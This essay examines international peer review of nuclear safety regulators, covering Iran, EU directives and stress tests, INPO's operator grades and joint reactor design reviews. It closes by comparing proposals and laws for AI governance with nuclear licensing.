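Iran is the only state that has brought a power reactor into operation and remained outside the Convention, which has 98 parties. Its Russian-built reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, has a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts. Iran has not signed the Convention. Six other states have signed but not ratified it: Algeria, Israel, Monaco, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Sudan. None of the six has ever operated a power reactor.

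Taiwan, which is also not a party to the convention, operated reactors until it closed its last one in May 2025. The NRC has an arrangement to exchange technical information with Taiwan's regulator, as it does with those of more than 50 countries. Such bilateral contacts can provide some of what a regulator misses by not attending the convention's meetings. But they depend on good relations, and Iran has good relations with few of the countries that have the most experienced regulators.

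Because Iran is outside the Convention, it does not have to report to other countries, answer their questions or consult its neighbours about a new plant. It can still invite IAEA safety missions, and has done so at least twice, for reviews of its regulator in 2010 and of the operation of the Bushehr plant in 2018. IAEA safeguards inspectors have also visited Bushehr, but they do not review its safety.

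Even if Iran joined the Convention, its neighbours might not question it closely about Bushehr. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Iraq are all members and have a clear interest in the safety of a reactor on the Gulf, but none of them put a written question to any country in 2026. The United Arab Emirates, which runs its own reactors, did ask questions and would be better placed to press Iran on the details. For now, the review meetings make Iran's absence easy to notice but contribute nothing else to the safety of Bushehr.

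### Could a better treaty have helped?

Arguably, these cases are political failures that no safety treaty could cure. This argument is most convincing for Zaporizhzhia. Another article in the Convention would hardly have deterred a government willing to seize a nuclear plant by force, in breach of the UN Charter. Even international inspectors with full legal powers would have been behind Russian lines.

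That argument is less convincing for Iran. A treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join, but it can bind the countries that sell reactors. If the parties had agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to other parties, Iran would have had to choose between joining and losing its supplier, Russia, which is a party to the Convention. Exporters would dislike such a rule because they would lose customers, and the parties have never adopted one.

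The argument is weakest for the United States. A treaty of this kind could require a government to notify the other parties when it makes major changes to its regulator, and to host a review of the results within a year or two, but it could not stop a president and Congress from making those changes. Under such a treaty, Congress would have had an outside opinion on the new licensing rules while they were still easy to amend. But the United States would have had to accept these duties in advance, and it opposed compulsory reviews even in the months after Fukushima.

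## Peer review backed by law, insurers or joint technical work

Three arrangements give peer review more force than the Convention does, and each leaves licensing to national regulators. European Union law requires member states to have their regulators reviewed. In the United States, nuclear operators inspect and grade one another, and their insurer sees the results. Regulators from several countries sometimes examine a reactor design together before each decides whether to allow it.

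### A legal duty in the European Union

EU member governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, adopted *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* on 25 June 2009, almost two years before the Fukushima accident. A directive binds each state to a result but lets it write its own law to achieve that result. This one requires every state to assess its nuclear safety framework and regulator at least every ten years and to invite foreign peers to review them. States usually arrange the peer review by hosting an IRRS mission. The review is the same as anywhere else, but EU governments can no longer avoid having one altogether.

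The Council amended the directive on 8 July 2014, and member states had until 15 August 2017 to change their laws. According to the German Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, the regulator must now be effectively independent in its safety decisions. This goes further than Article 8 of the Convention, which requires only a separation of functions. Under the European text, a government would find it much harder to defend keeping its regulator inside a ministry that promotes nuclear power, as Japan did with NISA.

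The 2014 amendment also introduced topical peer reviews. The member states choose one safety topic, each assesses how its own plants deal with it, and the others review the assessments. The topics so far have been ageing and fire protection. Because every country answers the same technical questions at the same time, reviewers can see which countries' practices differ from the rest. They can ask, for example, why one regulator lets operators wait for a buried pipe to leak when others require regular checks. An IRRS team sees one country at a time, so it has to make such comparisons from memory.

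Topical reviews are slow. They began in 2017, and the European Parliament's *Community framework for the nuclear safety of nuclear installations* records that later ones must follow at least every six years. At that minimum rate, the tenth topic would come up in 2071. The states choose the topics, so they can put off one that would embarrass several of them.

Separately, after an accident that calls for emergency measures outside the plant, a state must invite an international review without undue delay. The review comes too late to protect that plant, but it means the government cannot leave the investigation entirely to the people who licensed it.

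The European Commission, the EU's executive body, monitors whether states comply. Its staff report, *Implementation of Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2022), reviews national practice article by article. If the Commission concludes that a state has broken the law, it can take the state to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can impose financial penalties, whereas the Convention has no comparable procedure.

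This power works best against breaches that a judge can easily establish, such as a state passing no law or letting ten years go by without a review. It would be far harder to prove in court that a regulator has too few inspectors, or that it accepted a flood estimate two metres too low. For existing plants, the directive requires "reasonably practicable" improvements, the same loose wording as in the Convention and the Vienna Declaration. The threat of court therefore mainly ensures that reviews take place, and does less to make regulators act on awkward findings. Neither the Commission nor the Court can shut down a reactor.

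### The stress tests of 2011 and 2012

Europe's most thorough review took place before the 2014 amendment. After the Fukushima accident, the European Commission asked member states to reassess their plants jointly, in what became known as the stress tests.

An ordinary safety analysis shows that a plant can withstand the flood in its design basis. In a stress test, the operator assumes a worse flood and works out the height at which the plant would lose its pumps, its generators and finally its ability to cool the fuel. The operator does the same for earthquakes, then assumes that all power has failed, whatever the cause, and calculates how long the staff would have before the fuel was damaged. As Burns describes, the European tests also covered the loss of the plant's heat sink (usually the sea or a river), the cooling of spent fuel, the strength of the containment and the management of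 a severe accident.

This method would have suited Fukushima Daiichi, where the official tsunami estimate was well below the level of the ground beside the reactors. A stress test in 2010 would have required an analysis of what a wave above ground level would do, even if nobody in Japan expected one. An honest analysis would have shown that it could disable nearly all the generators.

Operators did the calculations and national regulators checked them. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the national regulators and the Commission, then organised the peer review. Observers from the IAEA and a few other countries took part. ENSREG issued an interim report in November 2011 and the final one in April 2012. The tests included 15 reactors in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland, although EU law did not bind either country.

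The reviewers concluded that no plant had to suspend operation, but that many safety improvements were needed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers belonged to the profession that had licensed the plants, as did the American regulators who reached the same conclusion about their own reactors. The list of improvements was more useful, because ENSREG published the resulting national action plans on its website, where anyone could later check what a country had promised.

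Burns notes, however, that carrying out a particular improvement remained a matter for national regulation. If a regulator gave an operator ten years to install a backup pump, its peers could object, but they could not shorten the deadline. The stress tests also show that governments will accept a deep review without a legal duty after a frightening accident. The duty is more valuable during long periods without an accident, when nobody would otherwise ask for a review.

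### How American operators grade one another

Operators have built a tougher system among themselves. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit. Membership is voluntary, but every company licensed to build or operate an American nuclear power plant has always belonged. They joined because they expected the public to blame all of them for an accident at any one plant.

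The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, described how INPO's inspections worked around 2010. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report. They watched control room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observed start-ups and shutdowns. A single site thus received about as many reviewers as an IRRS mission has for a whole country, and for longer.

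In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO reports a budget of about $110 million and a workforce of about 375, including employees on loan. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Members pay according to how many sites and reactors they have.

INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. The oil spill commission reported that roughly 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared that honour to an Academy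 Award.

The public ratings of the American regulator, the NRC, distinguish good plants from mediocre ones much less than INPO's do. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the one below. The NRC checks compliance with federal rules, while INPO measures plants against a higher standard. A chief executive whose plant meets every rule therefore has little to fear from the NRC's scale, but can still learn from an INPO rating of 3, in front of competitors, that most other plants are better run.

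INPO's grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned mutual company, covers damage at the plant and the cost of decontamination. It has access to the grades and charges the best sites lower premiums. NEIL also requires its policyholders to be active members of INPO or to prove that they have equivalent oversight, which none had tried to do by the time of the oil spill commission's report. A poorly run plant therefore pays more every year, even if it has no accident. No finding by an IRRS team has such an automatic financial cost.

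If a company still does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. One utility executive told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." The last step is suspension, which would make insurance hard to get. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO had never needed to suspend a company.

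INPO did not have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The turning point came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy the inspectors, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

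INPO's criticism carried weight partly because the NRC, a regulator with legal powers, was ready to act on the same problems. The NRC stopped the reactors, and the dismissals came more than three years after the first reports. Still, few regulators could have removed a company's leadership so effectively, and the story is usually cited as proof of INPO's power.

### Did the grades make plants safer?

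American plants perform much better than they did when INPO was founded. By INPO's own account in 2007, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. At the end of 2024 the median capability factor, a related measure that leaves out losses beyond the plant's control, was above 93%.

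INPO has an interest in making these numbers look good, and its statements about recent progress do not quite agree. By 2030 it aims to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as forerunners of more serious ones. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging", and that scrams had risen in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years. A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place said in an interview that the industry had beaten its annual target every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy.

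It is harder to tell how much of the long improvement was due to INPO, because many plants also changed owners. From around 2000, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes in safety at plants that were sold and plants that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales while output rose. Her explanation, in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), is that a plant in a competitive market earns nothing while it is shut down, so its managers have good reason to avoid incidents.

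The finding is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. An effect that depends on two years of data is weak evidence, although Hausman answered their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). In any case, sales that began around 2000 cannot explain improvements in the 1980s and 1990s.

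*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that opening electricity markets coincided with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but with modest gains or none elsewhere, so competition alone does not seem to be enough. Perhaps it works better where operators already share data and borrow one another's experts, as the Americans and Canadians do through INPO, but the two countries have much else in common that could explain the difference.

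INPO very probably helped, but nobody can say by how much. None of these comparisons measures its own effect, because every American operator joined, leaving no plants outside for comparison. Hausman's method can't show INPO's effect either, since the plants that were sold and those that were not all had the same inspections. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power to INPO's work, but it relied on a model. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry association NEI, gives credit to the utilities, the NRC, INPO, and rules that concentrate on the greatest risks, which is a diplomatic answer but may be the most accurate one available.

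The measures also favour safety that pays for itself. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. A reactor with six scrams a year would lose about $60 million, so its owner would want to prevent them even without INPO's encouragement. A higher sea wall brings no such return in an ordinary year. A plant could run for decades at 93% of its capability and earn a rating of 1 from its peers, yet be unable to survive a flood that its design did not account for.

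### What the operators' reviews can miss

INPO has had a serious failure of this sort. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's regular evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had caught it in time. INPO later blamed a weak safety culture. It is good at spreading a lesson quickly once somebody has learned it, and it sent recommendations to every American plant and checked that each had acted on them.

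Outside the United States, the corresponding body is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry set up after the Chernobyl accident. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four regional centres. The Atlanta centre's members include operators in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The network has closer contact with some plants than governments do. Mexico asked no questions at the Convention's 2026 review meeting, yet its operator undergoes WANO reviews. INPO staff also visit a new type of reactor at Shidao Bay in China several times a year.

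WANO is the weaker of the two bodies. INPO started ten years earlier, and Place said INPO was still helping WANO adopt the kind of continuous monitoring that the Atlanta centre already uses. Politics also affects WANO. Several utilities left its Moscow centre for the Paris one because of the war in Ukraine, and American export controls have reduced what INPO can share abroad.

TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to WANO when the tsunami struck, but membership had not led it to protect its generators from a flood of that height. WANO's reviews, like INPO's, concentrate on how people run a plant, whereas protection against a tsunami depends on the plant's site and design. Because WANO keeps its reports confidential, people who lived near the plant could not have found out before the accident whether a reviewer had raised the risk of a tsunami. INPO issued many warnings to its members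 after Fukushima, but it did not publish a general standard on resilience to external events until 2024.

INPO defends confidentiality more firmly than any other feature of its system. It tells members not to distribute its reports outside their companies and to keep them out of lawsuits, because staff would be less frank if outsiders could use their words. It makes exceptions for safety. INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants, and if a company fails to report a violation that federal rules require it to report, INPO must make sure the NRC learns of it.

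The argument for secrecy is reasonable for interviews and detailed reports but less convincing for the grade. People living next to a plant graded 4 have at least as much interest in knowing the grade as the chief executive of a distant utility. INPO would probably reply that companies would use lawyers to fight every grade if grades were public, and that may be right. Secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust a body whose directors run the companies it inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has objected to this conflict of interest and accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour.

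Voluntary membership is also under strain. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the US Department of Energy's pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. These companies have no reactors in commercial operation, so they would pay for inspections now and benefit from fewer shutdowns only later.

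The timing is unfortunate because the NRC has begun to rely more on the industry. Its chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. The NRC already accepts accreditation by an INPO board as evidence that a plant trains its staff properly. That is sensible for companies that belong to INPO, but it would be a mistake to cut inspections because of INPO's record and extend the cuts to companies that have never let INPO review them. INPO's success at Peach Bottom also depended on a regulator that was willing to shut the plant.

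The oil spill commission had foreseen some of these difficulties. It recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but only as a supplement to government oversight. It noted that INPO dealt with a small number of fixed sites and familiar designs, while oil companies used varied technology and were afraid of revealing it to competitors. New reactor companies resemble oil companies in this respect. Place told Gallier that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of them so they can start talking.

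### One design, several regulators

Several regulators examining a reactor design together can study technical details that IRRS missions and INPO's inspections leave aside, and they can do so before the plant is built.

The United States already does something similar within its own borders. The NRC can certify a standard design without reference to a site, and a company that later applies to build that design does not have to reargue the questions settled in certification. According to the NRC, it has certified seven designs, including a South Korean one, and has decided to extend the life of a certificate from 15 years to 40. Certification avoids repeated reviews, but every plant built under a certificate will share any flaw the reviewers missed.

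No international body can issue such a certificate. In 2006 a group of national regulators instead set up the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, with the Nuclear Energy Agency in Paris as its secretariat. Specialists from countries considering the same reactor compared their analyses and wrote common positions, which did not bind any of the regulators.

The best-known joint position concerns the EPR, the French reactor design built at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland. A reactor has a control system, which runs it from day to day, and a safety system, which takes over when something goes wrong. The safety system protects the plant only if it keeps working when the control system fails. In November 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators stated jointly that the EPR's original design did not keep the two systems independent enough, because there were too many complex connections between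 them. The regulators asked for changes, and both the manufacturer (Areva) and the operators agreed to make them.

The joint statement made it hard for Areva to dismiss the objection as one country's peculiarity, or to hope that the next regulator would be more lenient. But it came late, more than four years after construction had started at Olkiluoto 3, so the redesign affected a partly built plant. The same change was much less disruptive in Britain, where no EPR was yet under construction.

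The regulators agreed on the problem but did not adopt a single solution or issue a common licence. Each judged the revised system for its own country's plants. At Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish Government signed the operating licence and STUK gave permission to load fuel. The British and French regulators had no say in either decision.

Vendors now hope that shared reviews will make small modular reactors cheaper to license, since the business depends on selling the same design many times. The NRC lists as a major accomplishment its memorandum of cooperation with Canada and the United Kingdom, under which the three regulators have produced joint technical reports. Ontario Power Generation in Canada and the Tennessee Valley Authority in the United States have both chosen the same small reactor, the BWRX-300, so the two countries' regulators need answers to many of the same questions. Each country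 still applies its own rules and issues its own licence, as with the Finnish small reactor that five regulators examined together.

Regulators that share a review save money mostly by dividing the work, but most of the safety benefit comes from repeating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three regulators has a 60% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If all three examine the whole design independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 94%. If each examines a different third, only one of them looks at the part with the flaw, and the chance falls to 60%. A reasonable compromise would be to divide the routine analysis and have every regulator check the systems whose failure would matter most, as the three regulators reviewing the EPR in effect did.

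Regulators that divide the work also have to rely on each other's judgement. If the NRC has to finish its reviews within 18 months under pressure from the White House, its partners have reason to ask how thorough its share was. But foreign buyers can keep a design safer than its home country requires. Place doubted that American radiation standards would move far from those elsewhere, because vendors want to sell their reactors widely. A company that designs only for a relaxed American limit may have to redesign the plant before a stricter regulator will license it.

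### Ranking the three

The table ranks the arrangements by how strongly each requires review, how deeply reviewers examine the technology, the consequences of a bad result, and how much the public can learn. INPO represents the operators' reviews because WANO is weaker on most of these criteria.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | EU law | INPO | Shared design review |
| Technical depth | Shared design review | INPO | EU law |
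| Consequences | INPO | EU law | Shared design review |
| Openness | EU law | Shared design review | INPO |

EU law imposes the strongest obligation of the three, because a government cannot leave the system without leaving the Union or changing the law. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but an established operator that left would risk its insurance. This pressure does not yet reach every company, as the new reactor companies show. Regulators are free to choose whether to join a shared design review.

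Shared design reviews rank first for technical depth because the reviewers argue about circuits and calculations. INPO knows more about how a plant runs, but takes most of the design as given. EU law ranks last because the review it requires every ten years covers the regulator's procedures. The stress tests would have ranked much higher, but they were done only once, and topical reviews cover just one subject every six years.

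INPO's findings are the most certain to have consequences, since a poor grade raises insurance premiums and can end an executive's career. The EU can penalise a state, although it would struggle to do so over a technical judgement. Its stress tests still led to action plans across the continent. A shared design review adds no sanction of its own. Areva changed the EPR because each of the three regulators already had the power to refuse it.

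The ranking by openness is the easiest to justify. Anyone can read the European action plans and the regulators' position on the EPR, though not the manufacturer's confidential drawings. Only the chief executives, the plants' managers and the insurer see INPO's grades.

Of the three, the European combination of a legal duty and a stress test would have helped Japan most before 2011. The duty would have prevented the government from postponing a review indefinitely, and the test would have required TEPCO to explain what it would do if water reached the generators.

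## What AI proposals and AI laws take from nuclear licensing

In 2023 several prominent people proposed copying a nuclear institution to control AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted an equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. The NRC can refuse licences, though only in the United States, whereas the IAEA has no power to refuse them.

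### What "an IAEA for AI" can mean

People use the phrase "IAEA for AI" for at least three designs. Most proposals are for an agency that would inspect data centres to check that nobody is breaking an agreement, as safeguards inspectors check on nuclear material. An agency could instead license AI models itself, which the IAEA has never done with reactors. Or it could set standards and examine how well national regulators apply them, as the IAEA does in IRRS missions.

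OpenAI's proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), combines inspection with licensing. An international authority would oversee projects above some level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how models are deployed. According to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*, companies would first draw up possible requirements for countries to implement. The authority would deal with existential risks, while each country would decide matters such as what an AI may say.

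In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a more detailed plan that starts with national regulation. A company would notify its government before a large training run, the months-long computation that produces a model. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it would need the regulator's approval to begin. A regulator could also decide whether the finished model may be released. These two decisions correspond roughly to Finland's construction and operating licences. The risk assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already have to write safety cases for their plants.

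In Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with the findings of independent testers, and might later audit data centres. He describes one technique in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The test doesn't reveal the content of the computation to the auditor.

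Belfield sometimes confuses the IAEA's safeguards with its safety work. He likens shared methods of testing AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", and writes that the agency monitors the safety of power plants to ensure that firms and states comply. But safeguards do not assess safety. The mistake makes his plan seem to have more precedent than it has, because governments have never accepted compulsory IAEA monitoring of reactor safety.

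Two other works also draw on safeguards. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, possibly including on-site inspections and access to code. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes combining hardware-based verification with multilateral oversight modelled on the IAEA.

Few people propose international licensing or control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes one such proposal, in which Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the ideas behind the Baruch Plan of 1946. They acknowledge that it would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

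### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, came closest to a review of national regulators, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. National regulators would oversee the companies, and the organisation would check whether each state's oversight met an agreed minimum. Other states would ban imports of goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. To be certified, a state might have to write these bans into its own law. Countries would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas enforcing a treaty usually requires coordination.

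This would be much stronger than an IRRS mission. It resembles a rule that the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety never adopted, which would have had them supply reactors only to one another. Belfield suggests a similar condition for chips and thinks it would be practical because the market is so concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

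Trager and colleagues took their models from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Their table of institutions marks the IAEA as lacking a civilian focus. That makes sense if the table covers only the IAEA's safeguards work, but it leaves out the agency's reviews of civil nuclear regulators, which are the part of its work most like their proposal.

Other works borrow more loosely from nuclear safety. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws parallels with the IAEA's nuclear safety rules. A United Nations University paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), calls for the UN to promote common best practices, submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny and help countries that lack the capacity to regulate.

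AI proposals seldom mention the Convention itself. One exception is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also worked on the certification proposal. It lists the Convention among its precedents and notes that peer reviews promote continuous improvement. But it draws a single lesson from the Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, that governance should be "both coercive and cooperative", and the coercive part comes entirely from safeguards. The report also warns that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions.

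Proposals to copy IRRS missions are even harder to find. A forum post for AI readers, *AI relevant regulation IAEA*, lists several IAEA reviews that states can request, but it does not propose an AI version. Hatz's review of the academic literature mentions neither the Convention nor IRRS missions.

### Two studies of the nuclear precedent

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions to give advice on AI. She excluded works that made no recommendations, barely engaged with a nuclear case, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. That left 43 works, including some she found through reference lists. She sorted them by subject into the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety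 regulation.

The works on international institutions often discuss the IAEA, but most also stress its limits, and many reject copying any single institution. Some propose combining parts of several, such as the IAEA's monitoring and the scientific assessments of the UN's climate panel.

The works on domestic regulation are newer and more optimistic, and most of their ideas resemble Finnish nuclear regulation. They call for developers to show in advance that risks stay below set limits, and for a single outside body to oversee a model from development to deployment. One examines nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator liable for an accident and requires it to carry insurance. Another suggests that companies decide in advance which events they will have to report.

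Peer review of regulators is an international check on domestic regulation, so it falls between these two groups of works. This may help explain why researchers have paid it so little attention.

Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy can be useful despite large differences between the two technologies. It provides concepts such as deterrence and warnings about approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a sensible reply to critics who think that listing the differences settles the matter. But she selected works by people who already found the analogy worth using, so those works were likely to support her conclusion. And if the analogy also counts as useful when it shows that a policy will not work, it is hard to see what would count as a failure.

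In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied what companies can do voluntarily. They drew four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. From these lessons they made two recommendations for national regulators and five for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded. They conclude that voluntary schemes can serve an important function because these schemes draw on the companies' own expertise.

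The study chose the two industries because industry groups had been key to making them safer, so they are not a neutral sample. The American nuclear operators' scheme also depended on a regulator that could shut plants down. A group of AI companies could copy the operators' inspections and grades fairly quickly, but it could not supply such a regulator.

### Objections and replies

Many of the best-known objections concern safeguards. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that technical differences would make IAEA-style verification unworkable. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also doubts the comparison, and Hatz cites him on how hard digital technology is to detect. Inspectors cannot weigh a trained model as they can uranium, because it is a file, and anyone with access can copy it.

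Belfield answers that training requires physical resources, even though the model itself may be intangible. If past trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It would be very hard to hide because it would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. This argument applies to training new models, but not to controlling finished models that somebody has stolen or published. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would also weaken his case.

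This objection matters less for peer review of regulators, because a visiting team would read laws and interview officials, not count chips. The team would have difficulty knowing what a good regulator should require. Hatz and a co-author point out in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that reliably verifying the safety of advanced AI is currently very difficult, and that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. AI regulators often have no figure to check a safety measure against, whereas nuclear regulators can compare a sea wall with an estimated wave height, even if the estimate later proves wrong.

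Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments" as a partial answer, under which development may continue unless tests reveal a capability that everyone agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. This would give a regulator something definite to check, provided the tests can detect the capability.

Some critics also argue that the bombing of Hiroshima united governments and that nothing has yet done the same for AI. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls that account too simple, and nuclear history supports the paper's view. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety came eight years after Chernobyl. Belfield sees considerable agreement among the leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security. He may be right, but governments agreed in 2011 that Fukushima was a disaster and still would not accept compulsory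 reviews.

Critics also often object that the IAEA's enforcement is weak. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, an American legal publication, Wasil examined how the agency and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with challenges in Iran, Syria and Russia, and argued that proposals for AI must account for them. This argument is a stronger objection to peer review than to safeguards, because the Convention has hardly any enforcement. Belfield considers the IAEA remarkably successful on the whole. Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in an article published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, also defend the nuclear model, and want the United States to lead AI governance without monopolising it.

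Peer review would also have to keep up with leading developers, which now release new models several times a year. Belfield wrote in 2024 that frontier AI moved in big jumps every one to two years, which would leave time to examine each generation, but that no longer holds. Peers who met every three years, as they do under the Convention, would mostly discuss models that companies had already replaced.

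A less common but serious worry is that the IAEA both promotes and controls nuclear technology. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, consider whether AI could use the same arrangement, and Belfield wants it for his proposed agency. A dual role would give countries without AI companies a reason to join. But the Convention requires states to separate promotion from regulation at home, and Japan's experience shows why. An AI safety agency should probably leave promotion to another body.

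Chatham House prefers the US Food and Drug Administration to nuclear regulation as a model for AI. AI products would be released in stages, with strict audits and risk assessments. Since the FDA can keep a drug off the market, an AI regulator that closely copied it would also run a national licensing system. Critics and supporters of the nuclear analogy are therefore closer on domestic regulation than their argument about the IAEA suggests.

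### Can any regulator refuse a frontier model?

Nuclear peer review assumes that each country has a regulator with the power to refuse approval, as Finland's STUK had at Olkiluoto 3. As of October 2026, no state appears to require a regulator's permission before a company trains a frontier model. The European Union and China come closest to controlling the release of models.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, test the model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers that do not comply risk a fine of up to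 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

These powers are more like an order to shut down a running reactor than a licensing decision. But a recall cannot retrieve copies of a model that a company has published for anyone to download, whereas a reactor stays where it is when the regulator closes it. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so a company can train a model elsewhere and use it internally without dealing with the Commission.

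The Commission is also not independent in the sense used in nuclear regulation, because its AI Office both enforces these rules and supports the development of European AI. The Court of Justice can at least review the Commission's decisions.

China controls release more tightly in one respect, because officials can refuse a launch. Its 2023 rules on generative AI, which the World Internet Conference cites, require services offered to the public that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, this works as an approval before launch. But the review largely covers content, and the rules exempt models not offered to the public in China. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also an organ of the Communist Party and does not claim to be independent.

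The United States has moved away from federal regulation. An executive order in force when Belfield wrote required companies to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states have since passed their own laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

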